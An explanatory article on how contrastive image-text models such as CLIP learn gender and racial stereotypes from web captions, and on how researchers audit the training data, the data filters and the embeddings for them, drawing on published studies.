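# Social stereotypes in contrastive image-text models such as CLIP, and how to audit for them before deployment

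## How contrastive image-text models work and how they learn stereotypes

Contrastive image-text models turn pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that software can measure how well a picture matches a phrase. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers use CLIP and its successors to search photo collections, sort images into categories, recommend products and let AI assistants describe pictures.

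The models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images and their accompanying text. They learn what a dog or a beach looks like, but they also pick up social stereotypes. For example, they may associate women more closely than men with nursing, or some ethnic groups more closely than others with crime. These associations result from how the models learn, not from rules written by engineers. A company that wants to build a product on such a model has to audit it, which means testing it for these stereotypes, preferably before anyone uses the product.

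### Two encoders and one space

A contrastive image-text model has two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each is an encoder: it turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers or more, the embedding. Both encoders produce lists of the same length, so software can treat a picture and a phrase as two arrows in one space and compute how closely they point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For an image embedding $v$ and a text embedding $t$,

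$$s(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

where $v\cdot t$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\|v\|$ and $\|t\|$ are the lengths of the arrows. The result lies between −1 and 1. In practice CLIP's scores for photographs and plausible captions bunch in a narrow band, often between 0.2 and 0.3, so small differences carry a good deal of weight.

The two arrows line up only after training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, trained the encoders on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch the procedure computes the similarity of every image with every caption. That makes a little over a billion scores, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. The procedure then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs relative to all the others. The quantity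 it tries to make small is the symmetric contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of a true pair. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$ among all $N$ images. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. The model learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters, but Radford and colleagues did not let it fall below 0.01.

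Google's SigLIP models keep the two encoders and the shared space but remove the competition among captions. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as judging each combination of image and text separately as matching or not matching.

### Why the loss rewards stereotypes

The formula contains only similarities between pictures and captions, with no term for meaning, so any feature of a picture that helps to single out its caption can lower the loss. Fur and ears, for example, help match pictures to captions containing "dog". If the word "nurse" appears more often with pictures of women than with pictures of men, visible signs of gender help match pictures to captions containing "nurse", and training will push the encoders to use them.

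The mathematics makes this exact. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced this family of losses, derived the score that makes the loss as small as it can be, and *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates the result for the symmetric version. For an image $x$ and a text $y$ the best possible score, after division by the temperature, is

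$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The numerator is the probability of drawing $x$ and $y$ together as a pair. The denominator is the probability of drawing them together if all the captions were randomly shuffled. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance.

Consider a hypothetical training set of 1,000 photographs of people in white coats, half of them women. The word "nurse" appears in 100 captions, 90 of them for photographs of women. "Doctor" appears in another 100, 30 of them for photographs of women. "Nurse" is therefore 1.8 times as common in captions for women as in the whole collection, while "doctor" is only 0.6 times as common. If nothing else in the pictures separates the two jobs, the ideal model will favour "nurse" over "doctor" for a woman by a factor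 of three. Including equal numbers of women and men does not prevent this, because the loss depends on how often each word appears with each group.

Whether the model learns to use gender depends just as much on the rest of the picture. If a badge or an operating theatre already settles which caption fits, gender adds no information and the loss doesn't reward using it. The loss rewards using gender only when the other cues leave the caption uncertain. Stereotypes should therefore be strongest for words that a photograph cannot settle, such as judgements of character, provided that captions use those words more for one gender than another.

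Real models only approximate the ideal score. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the prediction holds, using a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images and the CLIP models that others had trained on it. For more than 2,000 words for social roles and occupations, the study compared how often each word accompanied women rather than men with how strongly the models associated the word with either. A linear fit on the first measure explained roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the second, which is about what the theory would predict. This is a correlation across words, and the sizeable unexplained variation may come from indirect links between words or from amplification during training.

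### From a small gap to a confident label

CLIP can sort images into categories it was never specifically trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot labelling. The user writes each category in words, usually inside a phrase such as "a photo of a doctor", and CLIP picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's.

Take a photograph of a woman in a white coat, and suppose that it scores 0.24 with "doctor" and 0.26 with "nurse". To turn the scores into probabilities the software repeats the calculation inside the loss, a step known as softmax. It divides each score by the temperature, here 0.01, which gives 24 and 26, and then compares the exponentials:

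$$P(\text{nurse})=\frac{e^{26}}{e^{24}+e^{26}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

"Doctor" gets the remaining 12%. A gap of 0.02 between the two scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, has produced a confident label. With a temperature of 0.1, the same scores would have given 55% and 45%. Much of the 88% comes from the temperature, so it doesn't measure how strong the evidence in the photograph is.

The list of labels also affects the result. Adding a third option, "a person in a white coat", with a score of 0.30 gives that option 98% of the probability and leaves "nurse" with less than 2%, even though the embeddings of the photograph and of the word "nurse" haven't changed. Auditors who look only at final labels can therefore make a stereotype appear or disappear by editing the list. If they look only at similarities, they may dismiss a gap as trivial even though it decides the label.

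### What developers build on the models

Zero-shot labelling is one use among several, and the uses differ in how much further training stands between the embedding and the result.

| Use | What the software does | Further training on top |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot labelling | Compares an image with a list of written labels | None |
| Image search | Ranks stored images by similarity to a phrase or another image | Usually none |
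| Filtering training data | Drops image-caption pairs with low similarity | None in the plain version; some developers fine-tune the filter |
| Scoring generated images | Uses the similarity of prompt and picture as a grade | None in the plain version |
| Captioning and answering questions about images | Passes the image encoder's output to a language model | Yes: a connecting layer and usually the language model |
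| Recommendation | Finds items that look alike, or passes embeddings to a ranking model | None for look-alikes; the ranking model learns from users' behaviour |

Where developers use the embedding unchanged, an association in the encoders can directly affect the result. Search can rank pictures by similarity alone, without the softmax. For the query "a photo of a doctor", the woman in the white coat, at 0.24, ranks below every man who scores 0.25. In a large collection, that difference can move her picture from the first page of results to one that few users open. A filter with a cut-off between those two scores would remove her picture from the next model's training data, even though its caption, "doctor", is correct. The same gap would lower the grade of a generated picture. Similarity is also a limited measure of quality for generated pictures. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality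 Image Generation* (2025) argues that it credits only what image and prompt share, so texture or atmosphere beyond the prompt can lower a picture's score.

Captioning systems can use CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder. LLaVA, an early open assistant that can discuss images, connects the image encoder to a language model through a projector, a small trained layer that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Developers commonly freeze the image encoder, leaving it unchanged while they train the projector and the language model. So the captioner still depends on what the image encoder preserves or discards about a person, but its words come from a language model with its own associations. A test that compares CLIP's image and text embeddings is less informative about such a captioner than about a search engine that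 uses both encoders. Some product search also uses only the image encoder, and *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) tested several contrastive image-text models this way, matching photographs to photographs.

The encoders now in common use are OpenAI's original CLIP; OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation with versions trained on public data; Google's SigLIP 2; and Meta's MetaCLIP, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents the last of these as a strengthened CLIP recipe. The original CLIP is still widely used. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, lists 28.8 million downloads for one 2021 version, compared with 2.4 million for FashionCLIP, an adaptation for clothing, and about 400,000 for a large OpenCLIP model. Newer encoders do better inside assistants. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*,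 Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 encoder configurations with three small language models, and the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families consistently ranked highest. Some recent models have no separate image encoder. Google's Gemma 4 12B feeds image patches straight into the language model (*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026), so an audit of contrastive encoders would not cover it.

### Stereotyped associations, performance disparities and harm

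People use "bias" for at least two faults in these models. One is stereotyped association, a systematic tendency to match one social group more closely than another with a trait, role or judgement that the image gives no evidence for. For example, a model might match some faces more closely than others with "criminal". A portrait can't show whether someone has committed a crime, so there is no correct answer to score the model against. The other is performance disparity, a difference between groups in how often the model is right. For example, a model might recognise stoves more reliably in rich households than in poor ones, which can happen without any stereotype.

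Reducing a model's stereotyped associations does not necessarily make its accuracy more equal across groups. Tschannen and colleagues measured how often their models matched pictures of random objects, such as cars, with men rather than women. One version of the older SigLIP chose men about 85% of the time. The SigLIP 2 model of the same size, trained on data that the developers had filtered to reduce such associations, came within about seven points of an even 50% split. But SigLIP 2 brought little or no benefit when they compared accuracy on everyday objects across income levels and world regions. The two tests concern different groups, so their results are only loosely comparable, but reporting only the first would have made the model look better than the two results together do.

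The two faults also reinforce each other. If the captions on the 200 invented "nurse" and "doctor" photographs are all true, a model that labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor is right 160 times, far better than chance. But it mislabels every female doctor and no male doctor. Relying on even an accurate statistic concentrates the errors on the people who depart from it, which answers the common defence that such models merely reflect the world. Captions are also a poor record of who works in any profession.

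Two formal criteria of fairness, both set out by Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, correspond roughly to the two faults. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the model assigns a label, $Y=1$ when the label is true, and $Z$ for the person's group. Demographic parity asks that the model assign the label equally often to both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=0)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=1)$$

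Equality of odds asks for equal rates among people for whom the truth is the same:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=0,\,Y=y)=P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Z=1,\,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

A labeller that made no mistakes would label 75% of the women and 12.5% of the men in the invented set as nurses. It would satisfy equality of odds but badly violate demographic parity. A difference in how often a model applies a label to each group is therefore weak evidence of a stereotype, unless the test images differ only in the group shown or no image could justify the label.

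Bias can be measured in the model before anyone builds it into a product (encoder bias) or in the finished search tool, captioner or recommender (system bias). Lee and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic bias, and define the extrinsic kind as a gap in performance. That definition is too narrow for image search, where a query for "CEO" that returns mostly men is a stereotyped association in a finished system.

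Harm depends on how people use a model's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish representational harm, which is portraying a group unfavourably or failing to recognise it, from allocational harm, which is distributing resources or opportunities unevenly. Their survey cites the image-recognition program that tagged photographs of Black people as "gorillas", an error that was degrading whether or not anyone lost money. If a hiring site ranks women's profile pictures lower for "software engineer", the ranking both portrays the profession as male and deprives particular women of work. Both systems can use the same encoder, so an encoder's bias score is not enough to predict how much harm will follow.

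### Perceived group labels

Comparing groups requires assigning people to them. Web photographs seldom come with the subject's own account of their gender, race or age, so researchers rely on perceived group labels, which a human annotator or a classifier assigns from appearance. Girrbach and colleagues used classifiers to label nearly 200 million detected human figures, with two genders and seven categories of race or ethnicity, plus options for mixed or unclear cases.

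Perceived labels are suited to testing whether an image encoder treats people who look female differently from people who look male, because the encoder receives only pixels. They cannot show how a model treats transgender or non-binary people as such, or people who identify with an ethnic group that strangers would not place them in. They also contain errors and reflect the annotators' own assumptions.

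Racial categories vary from study to study, and Lee and colleagues found lists with between two and seven races. Some researchers grade skin tone instead of race. They use either the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to estimate how skin responds to ultraviolet light, or the ten-step Monk scale, which distinguishes more dark shades. Skin tone is easier to define than race, but it is a different variable. A test that sorts faces by skin tone can miss a stereotype about Middle Eastern people, because many of them have the same skin tone as people the annotators would call white.

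## Audits of the training data

The training objective rewards a model for learning which words accompany which people, so the training data is an obvious place to look for stereotypes. An auditor can count who appears in the images and which words accompany them without running the model. This requires access to the data, so most of the public evidence comes from a few open collections, especially those of LAION, a nonprofit that builds free alternatives to large companies' private datasets.

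LAION-400M, released in 2021, lists about 414 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The text in each pair is the image's alt-text, a description that the web page supplies for screen readers and for when the image fails to load. Alt-text is poor in quality, and many site owners write it to attract search engines.

### The first audits of LAION

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M within weeks of its release. Harmless queries such as "Asian", "Latina" and "aunty" on the dataset's search page returned images from pornographic websites.

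The search page ranked pictures with CLIP, so its results reflected both the contents of the collection and CLIP's associations with each word. To separate the two, the researchers searched the captions directly. Of 34,516 captions containing "desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, 34% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or the web address, compared with 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". These are rough estimates, because the list of terms included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses. LAION had estimated that explicit material made up under 1% of the whole collection. Both figures could be right, because material that is rare overall can still make up a large share of what accompanies one group's name, and the training loss responds to that share.

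In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a later English collection of about two billion pairs. The classifier flagged 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second, an increase of about 15%. The paper's headline figure is a more cautious 12%, because it compares the top of the first confidence interval with the bottom of the second.

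The increase is statistically solid, but the dataset's size alone may not explain it. Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION had also loosened its filter for image-text pairs. The comparison also depends on one classifier, whose reliability across varieties of English nobody had tested.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

These early audits dealt mostly with text and could not show who was in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in all the images that were still available. LAION distributes links rather than images, and the researchers could not retrieve about 9% of the pairs when they collected their copy in September 2022.

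An object detector drew a box around every person it found, 277 million in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A human annotator checked the detector's work on 200 images and found it fully correct in 82.5% of them.

Three AI models that can describe images sorted 3 million boxes by gender into female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labelled the same way, and used most of them to train a SigLIP classifier. That classifier then labelled the full set.

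For race and ethnicity, the researchers gathered pictures whose alt-text contained a country name or an ethnic term, and kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes for the Black category but only 2.7% for the Latino category. The classifier therefore learned from people whose appearance fitted a category unusually well. It was right 87% of the time on held-out pictures chosen in the same way, but that accuracy may not hold for more ambiguous faces.

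Two people labelled 648 images by hand, which provided a better check on the classifier. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For race and ethnicity, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the humans, and was 0.654 between the two humans, so the classifier did about as well as a third person would have. The humans often disagreed over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. Gender was easier to label. The classifier never confused male with female in this sample, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the humans chose "unclear".

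About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people made up about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes had no clear race or ethnicity. The classifier put White people in the unclear category more often than it did people of other groups, so their true share is probably higher.

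### Crime words and negative captions

Counting how many people from each group appear in a dataset is not enough to reveal a stereotype. Girrbach and colleagues therefore found the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole collection.

| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
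| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means the Middle Eastern share roughly tripled, though from a low base, because people labelled Middle Eastern appear in only a small fraction of the images.

The captions do not necessarily describe these people as criminals. The list contains "thief" and "terrorist", but also "assault", "arrest", "prosecution" and "battery". A caption with one of those last four words might be about a victim, a police officer or a lawyer, and "battery" might refer to a phone battery. This matters a great deal for judging the captions but much less for predicting the model's behavior, because the model learns from the pairing of image and word whatever the person's role in the story.

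Labelling errors could also distort the measured gap, because people often disagree about who looks Middle Eastern. Random errors would tend to shrink the gap, but if the classifier used a uniform or a ruined street as evidence of Middle Eastern origin, its errors would enlarge it.

The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. The researchers scored each caption with VADER, a program that rates text by the emotional charge of its words, and excluded the neutral ones. Of the remaining captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% of those for women. Captions for people labelled Middle Eastern were negative most often, at 40%.

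A hate-speech classifier gave the opposite result for gender, flagging captions about women more often than captions about men. Its developers had trained it to detect misogyny, and many of its high scores came from sexual content. Captions about women can be more pleasant on average and still contain more abuse, which an average sentiment score would not show.

### From counts to the model's associations

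Finding these patterns in the data does not show whether a model absorbs them. For gender, Girrbach and colleagues, mentioned earlier, compared data and model using two numbers for each of 2,261 social roles and occupations, all of which appeared at least 100 times in the captions.

The first number describes the data. Among images whose caption contains the word and which show only women or only men, it is the proportion showing women. The second describes the model:

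$$d(c)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in F}\,s(x,c)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in M}\,s(y,c)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in F\cup M}\,s(w,c)}$$

Here $c$ is the word, $F$ and $M$ are sets of test images of women and men, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The numerator is the word's average similarity to images of women minus its average similarity to images of men. Dividing by the standard deviation over all the test images puts the words on a common scale. A positive $d(c)$ means the word is closer, on average, to the images of women.

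The gender balance of occupations in the training data correlated with how strongly the model associated them with women. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the correlation was 0.84 when the test images came from LAION itself, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two other image sets. A straight line therefore explains 57 to 71% of the variation. Twelve CLIP models showed the same trend. An auditor could have predicted fairly well which occupations the model would associate with women from the captions and gender labels alone.

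Some of the unexplained variation comes from the measurement, since changing the test images alone moved the result by 14 percentage points. The relationship also curves slightly. Words with a very strong male slant in the data had an even stronger one in the model, out of proportion to the counts. Words that appeared about equally often with women and men tended to lean male in CLIP, so balancing the pictures that go with a word may not be enough to neutralise it. Fitting a curve instead of a line explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation. The researchers did not test whether indirect links between words account for the rest.

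The training data predicted the model's associations least well for the most sensitive words. For 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between data and model was positive but low. Every crime word except "felony" leaned male in both, so the counts predicted the direction of the lean, but they were much less useful for predicting which crime words would lean furthest. This is partly because the sample was small and the words had similar slants, which left little variation to explain.

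The test was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few captions linked any given word to people who were not White. The study found that in LAION-400M, the share of Middle Eastern people tripled alongside crime words, but it did not measure how strongly CLIP absorbed this association.

Even for gender, proving that the data caused the associations would require changing the data and retraining the model, as some later experiments do.

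### CLIP as the filter for later models

LAION built LAION-400M by running OpenAI's CLIP over a larger pool of image-text pairs from the web and discarding every pair whose cosine similarity was below 0.3. Other developers then trained new CLIP models on the remaining pairs. A stereotyped association in those models may have started on the web, or filtering with the older CLIP may have strengthened it. The correlation between LAION-400M and the models trained on it is consistent with either explanation.

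Birhane and colleagues showed in 2021 how filtering training data by CLIP score can go wrong. They gave CLIP a photograph of the American astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The caption describing a portrait of an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. A filter with a cut-off of 0.3 would have discarded the true caption and kept the false one. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

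Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They used DataComp, a public benchmark for comparing ways to select training data, and applied its CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs. The filter keeps the 30% with the highest similarity. In a random sample of 100,000 images, Amazon's face-analysis software found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards.

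Roughly 29% of images with male faces survived filtering, compared with 25% of those with female faces. The gap was only 3.8 percentage points, but it made male faces about 15% more likely to survive and raised the number of men per 100 women from 142 to 164. Hong and colleagues measured a single round of filtering. If a model trained on the surviving pairs filtered the next dataset with the same slant, the figure would reach about 189.

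They call this pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already scarce. The pattern also appeared for language, as the filter kept 48% of English captions, compared with 30% of all captions, and generally kept a larger share of captions in Western European languages than in others. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The filter also favoured some stereotyped pairings. Captions containing "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" were more likely to pass if they mentioned women.

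The pattern did not hold for race. The researchers grouped faces by their similarity to a reference set of people who had stated their own race. The Black group was kept most often, the Asian group least often, and the White group, which made up two-thirds of the sample, second least often.

The filter kept 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women", about twice the overall rate, but it kept female faces less often than male ones. An auditor who read only the captions would have concluded that the filter favoured women.

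These findings don't prove that CLIP rejected images because of who was in them. Hong and colleagues note that images of some groups may come from websites with better alt-text, so a larger share of them would pass even an unbiased filter. Separating the causes would require image-text pairs that differ only in the group shown, but the next model will train on the skewed selection whatever the cause.

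Other filters are also biased. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied a program that developers use to choose training data for image generators by scoring images for beauty. Among its top-rated images, captions mentioning women were overrepresented, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the selected captions, and "gay" or "gays" in 102. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as reflecting the male gaze of Western art, so adding more pictures of women this way would hardly count as a correction.

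In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) say that filtering with OpenAI's CLIP is still popular and warn that the selected data inherit its biases. In their alternative, the model being trained periodically scores the whole pool, and the image-text pairs that match best then count double. This avoids relying on OpenAI's CLIP, but the model could drift towards a biased set of easy examples, so they keep the full pool in the training data. Stereotyped pairs may well be among the easy examples, so the method would need its own audit.

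### When the data is private

Outsiders cannot run these counts on the training data of the most widely used models. OpenAI has never released the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP. Google trained SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on its own WebLI collection, which contains 10 billion pairs in 109 languages according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026). People with access can audit such data. Girrbach and colleagues mention an earlier project that labelled gender and profession for a billion WebLI pairs, but its researchers did not release the labels or enough detail for others to repeat the work.

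An open collection can serve as a rough substitute for training data that is not public. Girrbach and colleagues applied their classifiers to CC12M, another public set of web images, and found much the same mix of people as in LAION-400M. It is reasonable to expect a similar mix in other large web scrapes. There is less reason to expect it in the original CLIP's training data, because OpenAI gathered the image-text pairs with 500,000 search queries and has not fully described how it filtered them.

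Open datasets can also be withdrawn. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, LAION's largest dataset. 404 Media reported that LAION then withdrew its datasets, including LAION-400M. LAION later released a cleaned version of LAION-5B called Re-LAION-5B. Girrbach and colleagues used the copy they had collected in September 2022, fifteen months before the withdrawal.

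## Association tests on the embeddings

Auditors who can run a model can test its encoders without seeing its training data, by giving it pictures and phrases and comparing the embeddings. The standard method is the association test, which researchers adapted from a psychological test of attitudes that people may be unwilling or unable to report.

### From reaction times to cosine similarity

The Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort things. A participant might press one key for flowers and pleasant words, and another for insects and unpleasant words. The second round swaps the pairings, so insects share a key with pleasant words. People who are slower in the second round presumably associate flowers with pleasantness more readily than they do insects. Psychologists then replaced the flowers and insects with names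 or faces from different social groups.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test to word embeddings, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) traces the test's spread to image encoders and then to CLIP. The CLIP version usually compares pictures of people with words, using the same similarity score that a search or labelling tool would use.

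The simplest form tests a single image $i$ against two sets of words, such as pleasant words $A$ and unpleasant words $B$:

$$d(i)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(i,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(i,b)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in A\cup B}\cos(i,w)}$$

This is the same calculation as in the audit of LAION-400M, except that it compares one image with two sets of words instead of one word with two sets of images. The result, $d$, is called the effect size.

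Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.26 and 0.24 to "peace" and "friend", and 0.22 and 0.20 to "grief" and "disaster". The averages are 0.25 and 0.21, so the numerator is 0.04. The standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.0258, and $d$ is about 1.55. (This uses the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of values. Dividing by the number of values gives 1.79, so an audit report should state which formula it used.)

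If every gap shrinks tenfold, so that the similarities are 0.233, 0.231, 0.229 and 0.227, the numerator falls to 0.004, but the standard deviation also falls tenfold, and $d$ is still 1.55. The effect size measures how consistently the two sets of words separate, whatever the size of the gap. But the size of the gap can matter a great deal in use. A labelling tool with a temperature of 0.01 would give the closer of two labels 98% of the probability if their similarities differed by 0.04, but 60% if they differed by 0.004.

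To compare two groups of people, the test first gives each image a score $s$, which is its average similarity to the words in $A$ minus its average similarity to the words in $B$. It then takes the average score of each group of images, $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$, and divides the difference between them by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores of all the images together:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

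By convention, researchers call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They usually check whether a result could be due to chance with a permutation test, which regroups the items in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the observed one. Two groups of eight items allow 12,870 groupings, but two groups of two allow only six, so even a perfect separation between such small groups would be weak evidence.

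### White faces, "American" and "person"

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, checked the single-image version against human judgement, using 25 pleasant words, 25 unpleasant words and 900 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. CLIP's effect sizes correlated with the human ratings at 0.77. The test can therefore detect pleasantness in pictures generally, but this result doesn't validate it for subtler concepts or for comparisons between faces.

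In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP links being American with being White, as psychologists had found that people do. They used the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 portraits of volunteers in the United States who stated their own race or ethnicity. Everyone faces the camera against a white background, and the study used only neutral expressions, which rules out many other explanations for a difference between groups.

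The researchers compared the faces with eight in-group words, such as "we" and "ours", and eight out-group words, such as "they" and "theirs". In CLIP, White faces were closer to the in-group words than Asian faces ($d=0.46$) or Latino faces ($d=0.45$) were. These differences are moderate. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random White face would score higher than a random Asian face about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

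White and Black faces did not differ on the test with pronouns ($d=-0.01$). But White faces were closer than Black faces to the phrase "a photo of someone who is patriotic", with an effect size of 0.52. An auditor who tested only the pronouns would have missed this association.

The scores also poorly predicted how a finished system would treat each group. Wolfe and Caliskan ran the pronoun test on BLIP, which combines contrastive training with text generation, and found a larger gap between White and Latino faces (0.65) than between White and Asian faces (0.51). They then asked a question-answering version of BLIP whether each person was American. It answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. Part of the mismatch may come from the wording, since "we" and "they" refer to nationality only indirectly.

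The same study ranked the faces by how well they matched "a photo of someone who lives in" each US state. The racial mix of CLIP's results tracked the census fairly closely, but with too many Black and Asian faces. Wolfe and Caliskan conclude that CLIP doesn't link "American" with White simply because White people are the largest group. This part of their argument is weak because they ranked equal numbers of faces from four groups, so even a random selection would have contained more Black and Asian people than most states do.

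Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP for hypodescent, or the "one-drop rule", which is the practice of assigning people with mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. They used an image generator to blend Black, Asian and Latino faces into White ones in 21 steps, making 1,000 series for each combination of group and gender. They then compared every picture with labels such as "a photo of a Black person" and "a photo of a White person". The table gives the share of halfway pictures that CLIP matched more closely to the minority label.

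| Blend | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and White | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Latino and White | 75.8% | 45.2% |
| Black and White | 69.7% | 53.8% |

The pattern is clear for women, but the results for men are close to even, whereas earlier experiments with human participants found stronger effects for men. An image halfway between two faces in the generator's numerical representation may also not look halfway to a person, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the difference between women and men.

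CLIP may match mixed faces to the minority label because only that label's similarity changes much with the face, rather than because the model learned a rule about ancestry. In every series, similarity to the "White" label barely changed as the face changed, and its correlation with similarity to plain "person" was 0.60 to 0.82. For the minority labels, the correlation with "person" never exceeded 0.40. Captions that seldom mention that someone is White could produce this pattern, because training would then link the word only weakly to White faces.

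*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) reports further evidence of this default. When the available labels were "a photo of a person" and labels naming a race or ethnicity, CLIP assigned the "person" label to 47.9% of White people, compared with 5.0% or less of people in each of five other groups.

The hypodescent study also found that the more closely a picture matched the "Black" label, the more strongly the model associated it with unpleasant words. Across the 21,000 pictures of men in the Black–White series, the correlation was 0.48, and for women it was 0.41. Similarity to the label therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in unpleasantness, a substantial share given that the faces are supposed to differ only in apparent ancestry.

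Researchers have used the same approach for other biases. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2023 study that repeated several psychology experiments on sexual objectification with CLIP models, mainly using the two-group test. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models from three families for human-like first impressions of faces. The more widely people in a society shared an impression, the more strongly it appeared in the models. This is consistent with models learning stereotypes from large numbers of captions, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) likewise links encoder bias to the training data. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, found stereotypes in how Google's and OpenAI's image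 generators alter faces, but they did not test associations in CLIP's embeddings.

### Testing more words and more groups

The Wolfe studies each started with a particular stereotype. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, searched more widely, using So-B-IT, a list of 374 words covering areas such as crime, health, occupation, appearance and religion. For each word, they calculated an effect size comparing one group's faces with everyone else's. The faces came from FairFace, a public collection of photographs balanced across seven perceived racial groups.

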